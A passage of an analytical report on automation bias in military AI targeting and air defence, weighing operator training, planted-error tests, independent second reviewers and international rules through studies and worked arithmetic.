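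General lessons about a machine's fallibility can backfire. In the study by Dzindolet and colleagues, explaining why an aid might err increased people's trust in it. Operators probably need to know when their particular system fails and what evidence would reveal the failure. A general warning that AI can make mistakes gives a Patriot crew nothing to check. It would be more useful for them to learn that two radars close together can show the same false missile, so a second battery's report may not be independent.

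### Skill at the task itself

Operators who cannot identify a target without the software have no answer of their own to compare with the machine's, so they may open all the right images and still not see what is wrong. The best figures on this come from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

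| Radiologists | Correct ratings with correct advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the advice was correct. An army that certified its operators by testing them only on correct recommendations could therefore miss large differences in how well they catch errors. Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the advice was wrong.

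*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents and found that those with more advanced training were much less likely to follow the AI, with an odds ratio of 0.09. At that ratio, if half of the junior residents followed the AI, about 8% of the senior ones would. However, the sample was small, and the residents read written descriptions instead of interpreting images.

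Neither study randomly assigned people to gain experience, so the experienced doctors may have differed in other ways. A little practice is evidently not enough, since Bahner's students had all learned to diagnose faults by hand, yet most still followed the false diagnosis. Skill may also help less with errors of omission, because someone who knows how to diagnose a problem may still not look for one. Mosier's more experienced pilots were more likely to make these errors.

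Automation can also erode the skills operators need to supervise it. Hawley notes that operators get less hands-on practice once a machine takes over their tasks, and may lose basic proficiency. This is a good reason to schedule regular practice without the software, even though it takes time and the machine is usually faster. Operators who see only finished identifications may never learn what an ambiguous case looks like.

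### Patriot training after 2003

The Army's board of inquiry into the Patriot shootdowns criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgment. Hawley reports that the board called the system "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" trained to such a low standard. In a drill, a crew practises a fixed response to a threat it expects. Hawley argues that when crews perform these drills well, both the crews and their commanders come to believe the crews are ready for combat, because the Army evaluates them on the same drills.

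Drills are useful for teaching a crew to load a launcher or respond quickly to an obvious missile, but they don't teach it to question whether an apparent missile is something else. Hawley compares drilled crews to the software, which also performs well in familiar situations and badly in ambiguous ones. He recommends "tough cases" that stretch operators' understanding of the system. The Defense Science Board similarly called for confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

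According to Hawley's 2017 assessment, perhaps the most important change in the Army's training was accepting that the system is not always right. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 and taught trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject its identification of a track. But the Army mostly attached this material to the old courses without making them much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

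Hawley's team also worked with the Air Defense School on a more ambitious alternative, a demonstration course built around deliberate practice, in which expert operators coached soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. Hawley writes in Armed Forces Journal that the results were positive, but he gives no figures and describes no comparison group. Afterwards, units could buy more of the kind of training equipment used in the demonstration, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley's team considered more important.

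Operational tests support his view that the reforms fell short. After the 2006 test of new Patriot software, the Army's evaluators concluded that operating it required more than the training standard provided. The Pentagon's test director, Michael Gilmore, reached the same conclusion about a later test. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in software tests, especially when events departed from the script. One would expect this if crews had learned to recognise only the old accidents.

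These tests show that the new training was not sufficient, but not how much it helped, because they did not compare crews with and without it. Hawley himself doubts that training can fully solve the problem. He writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, because people are so bad at staying alert for rare failures.

Finding time for longer courses may also be hard. TWZ's *Overworked U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter* quotes an Army leader, Mingus, who called Patriot the service's "most stressed force element" and said that one battalion had spent close to 500 days in the Middle East. Long deployments give crews experience, but much of it is uneventful watching, which is poor practice for judging an ambiguous track.

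### Distrust, forgetting and new software

Training operators to reject wrong advice may also make them reject correct advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities in images with AI help. Three measures, including a permanent disclaimer, reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not make people better at telling when to rely on the AI. Some participants became more confident after relying on it badly. In air defence, too much distrust can be fatal. Hawley warns that a crew that gives the system too little freedom could be overwhelmed in an attack by many ballistic missiles at once.

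Practising with failures creates a version of this problem. Suppose the real software is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations. A realistic course with 200 cases would probably contain no failures, so instructors have to add some. If 20 of the 200 cases are failures, trainees may come away believing the software is wrong one time in ten. Bahner's experiment could not reveal this effect because the failure rate was similar in training and in the test. Instructors can tell trainees the real rate, but it will contradict what the trainees experienced in the course.

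It is also unclear how long the benefits of training last. Skitka and Bahner both tested people shortly after training, but not again months later. After training, an operator who sees hundreds of correct recommendations may gradually stop checking them. Refresher courses could help, though the right interval is unknown. Because personnel change often, some of the people on duty may never have taken the original course.

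A software update can make even recent training out of date. Hawley's team was mildly surprised by how often changes to Patriot's design required new training. Developers have made dozens of changes to Maven since the Minab strike. An analyst who learned that the old version does not flag outdated intelligence would have to learn which kinds the new version flags and which it still misses. Bahner's students learned to guard only against the failure they had experienced, so an update that removes one fault and introduces another could leave operators watching for the old one.

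### Wrong advice caught and right advice kept

A good trial would report how often trainees reject wrong advice and how often they accept right advice. The same two rates show whether an operator is rubber-stamping. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, also treats the ability to tell right advice from wrong as essential. A single score that combines the two rates can hide the fact that a trainee lacks this ability.

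An experiment on AI interfaces, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), shows how. The AI was right in 75% of cases. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of data and explanations. The first three rows below are the experiment's results, and the last two apply the same rates to less accurate AIs:

| | Overall advice only | Richest interface |
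|---|---|---|
| Right advice kept | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Appropriate decisions, with the AI right 75% of the time | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| The same, if the AI were right 50% of the time | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| The same, if the AI were right 25% of the time | 49.8% | 45.9% |

The richer interface improved the overall score only because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right, and they became worse at catching its errors. A training course could have the opposite effect, with operators catching more errors only because they reject more of the AI's recommendations, right or wrong.

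In a trial for weapons crews, researchers would randomly assign serving operators to the different kinds of training and compare both rates with those of a group that took the ordinary course. They would also test how well operators identify targets without the software, to see whether the training had improved that skill or only made them more willing to disagree with the software. The test should include a kind of failure that the training did not cover, and the researchers should repeat it several months later and again after the next major software update.

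## Changing the procedure: order of judgment, planted errors, second checks and written rules

Commanders and designers can change the review procedure as well as train operators. For example, they can decide when a reviewer sees the machine's answer, what else is on the screen, whether some cases are deliberate tests, and who looks at the target next. Most of the evidence on these changes comes from medicine, aviation and simulated luggage searches.

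### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An officer could record a judgment before seeing the software's. This should help against the weak form of automation bias, because the officer has to look at the evidence. Investigators could also use these records to count how often officers gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the idea in *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right, so the procedure made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. They took no longer, but when they disagreed with the AI they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

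A larger experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), had more encouraging results. It tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by asking for their own answer first or making them wait for the AI's. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which could be a problem in a headquarters where staff can find ways around a design they dislike.

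People who commit to an answer before seeing a machine's advice can still defer to it. Holbrook's participants and the West Point cadets all answered first, but Holbrook's participants still changed their answers more than half the time when the robot disagreed. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so the results cannot show whether answering first helped. No published military test seems to compare the two orders.

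Targeting software creates a further difficulty, because a nomination itself reveals the machine's answer. An officer who receives a man's name from Lavender knows that the software flagged the man, even if the score is hidden. To conceal the answer, the army would have to mix in people whom the software had not nominated. If these people made up half the queue, officers would have twice as many cases to review, and the army would need a safeguard against attacks on people included only for comparison.

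### Evidence and uncertainty on the screen

Designers can also display the software's level of confidence. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) gave 30 flight instructors a simulated aid for handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only its overall reliability, while the others saw a continually updated confidence estimate. The second group had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse course when their first response wasn't working.

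Such a display is only as reliable as its confidence estimate. At Minab, software that took the building's category from the old database could have shown high confidence in the wrong category. For a fixed site, showing the date when someone last confirmed the building's use may be more useful. A date from before the school opened would give the reviewer a specific reason to look at newer images.

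Knowing when to trust an AI may not lead to better decisions either. In an experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020), confidence scores helped people judge when to trust an AI, but did not make the decisions they reached with its help more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people also need knowledge that the AI lacks. For example, an officer who cannot tell a rocket launcher from a crane will gain little from learning that the software's confidence is only 60%.

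Putting the raw evidence beside the recommendation saves the reviewer from having to find it. But the students in Skitka's study had accurate gauges on the same screen and still followed most of the wrong instructions. Extra material can even make people more likely to agree with the recommendation, as the richest interface did in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

The nearest military test, the Israeli research with a replica targeting system, leaves open whether more detail helped personnel to reject wrong targets.

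### Planted errors

Airport security services insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. If the screener flags one, they see a message that it was a test; otherwise, the system records a miss. A targeting headquarters could do the same by adding recommendations it knows are wrong, such as one that labels a hospital as a barracks.

Investigators would then know which recommendations were wrong, something they rarely know in real targeting. Staff would also need to plant confirmed military sites, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score if the test included only errors.

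It takes many planted errors to get a useful estimate of how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the 95% interval for their true detection rate runs from about 39% to 78%. If they catch 120 of 200, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%, but at 12 minutes per case those 200 reviews take 40 hours. The planted errors must also resemble the software's real ones, because reviewers might catch every mislabelled hospital and still miss a school that has been listed in the database as a barracks for ten years.

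Planting errors may change how people search. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in images of simulated luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. More frequent errors might therefore keep reviewers alert. But later work by the same group found that when targets are common, people mainly become more willing to answer "yes", which also produces false alarms. In targeting, a false alarm would mean rejecting a correct recommendation.

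Planting errors is riskier with weapons than in luggage screening. Maven sends fire orders automatically after approval, so a planted target that got past the safeguards could lead to a real attack. In air defence, a false track could distract a crew from a real missile, so such tests belong in a simulator. No armed force appears to have published results from planting errors in live targeting.

### When a second check adds safety

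Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. An analyst checks them and rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The analyst passes the rest to an officer with the same abilities, and an attack needs both approvals.

| | Wrong attacks approved, of 100 | Right targets rejected, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 40 | 45 |
| Officer judges independently | 16 | about 88 |
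| Officer follows the analyst | 40 | 45 |

If the officer judges independently and catches 60% of the 40 errors that the analyst missed, 16 of the original 100 errors get through. If the officer follows the analyst, all 40 get through and the second signature only delays the decision.

The safety gain depends on how many of the analyst's missed errors the officer catches, which can differ greatly from the officer's overall detection rate. If the analyst catches 60 of 100 errors, an officer who catches the same 60 adds nothing, while an officer who catches only the other 40 ensures that every error is caught.

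A second reviewer should therefore have different evidence or a different method, and should not see the earlier decision. The lawyers and target reviewers at Minab had neither advantage if they read the same outdated entry.

Planted errors can test whether two reviewers are independent. If each catches 60 of 100 planted errors and their misses are unrelated, both should catch about 36 of the same errors, and together they should catch about 84. If both catch the same 55, together they catch only 65 and miss 35.

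The same arithmetic applies when an AI does the second check. Software can compare every building with recent images without getting tired, as Maven's new function for reassessing intelligence is meant to do. But a model that learned from the same data as the one proposing the targets will probably share many of its mistakes. The analyst may also check less carefully, knowing that software will check afterward. If the analyst's detection rate falls from 60% to 30% and the AI catches 40% of the remaining errors, 42% of all errors get through, slightly more than the 40% the analyst would have missed working alone.

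Medicine provides the best evidence that an automated reader can be useful. In a Swedish trial that Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023, about 80,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. The AI sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two. Radiologists detected 244 cancers in the AI-supported group and 203 in the other group. With AI support, the rate of false alarms was the same and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. But doctors can confirm a suspected cancer with a biopsy, whereas an army often never learns who was in a house it struck. No one has published a comparable trial of a second reviewer, human or AI, in military targeting.

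### What the rules require

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), an American initiative that more than 50 states have endorsed, says that states should train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally binding, and a government could follow this clause by holding a course without testing whether its graduates catch more errors.

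The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), advises states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", but sets no minimum. It also recommends understandable interfaces, training and testing in realistic simulations. Those simulations could produce a detection rate if they tested the crew as well as the weapon, but the draft does not recommend measuring one.

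Other parts of the draft would do more to make human approval measurable. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a September session, records Pakistan's argument that nobody can investigate an incident or hold individuals accountable unless a system's behaviour is traceable and explainable. Russia objected that these concepts were unclear. It also wanted to delete a paragraph on national procedures for investigating incidents because it considered the paragraph interference in states' internal affairs.

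The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Late in the negotiations, one delegation still praised the provisions on automation bias, according to a United Nations transcript. Austria later complained of deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It is unclear from the debates whether the clause kept its December wording. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards", according to another United Nations transcript.

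The report's scope may matter more than the wording of one clause. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the report's description of such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This seems to exclude software that only nominates targets for a person to approve, although automation bias does much of its harm there. The description would probably include a Patriot battery even in semi-automatic mode, because it depends on what a system can do. The article argues that the wording could also cover sensors and software that feed an autonomous weapon, so whether it covers a system like Maven may depend on what Maven is connected to.

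The treaty's review conference in November did not turn the report into binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. Because the conference works by consensus, Russia could block the word "negotiate", and states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement left open whether any future measures would be binding.

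American weapons policy deals with the problem less directly. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", to have interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and to undergo realistic testing. Testers could count how many wrong recommendations a crew rejects, but the directive sets no standard for this. In June 2026 the president ordered an update, which was due in early September.

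Witnesses criticized this approach at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, saying that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, including Steven Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. The commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, cannot legislate, so the hearing imposed no requirement on the Pentagon.

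### When slower approval costs lives

The main military objection to extra checks is that people the weapon is meant to protect can die if approval comes late. A Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile may have no time to consult a second officer, and an enemy rocket launcher may fire while the second officer is still examining the video. Even an instant check does harm if it stops correct attacks.

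In the example with the analyst and the officer, an independent second check prevents 24 wrong attacks but also blocks about 43 right ones. Suppose each wrong attack would have killed five civilians, so the check saves 120. If each enemy target that escapes goes on to kill one person, about 43 people die and the check still saves lives overall, but if each kills three, about 129 die and the check does more harm than good.

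The objection is much weaker for fixed sites. If reviewers wrongly reject a naval base, it will still be there when they look again the next day. The school at Minab had been separate from the base for about ten years, so taking another day to check it would have done little harm.

In air defence, much of the checking has to happen before a target appears. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were already too loose before the Tornado took off, and tightening them in advance would not have reduced the crew's time to decide.
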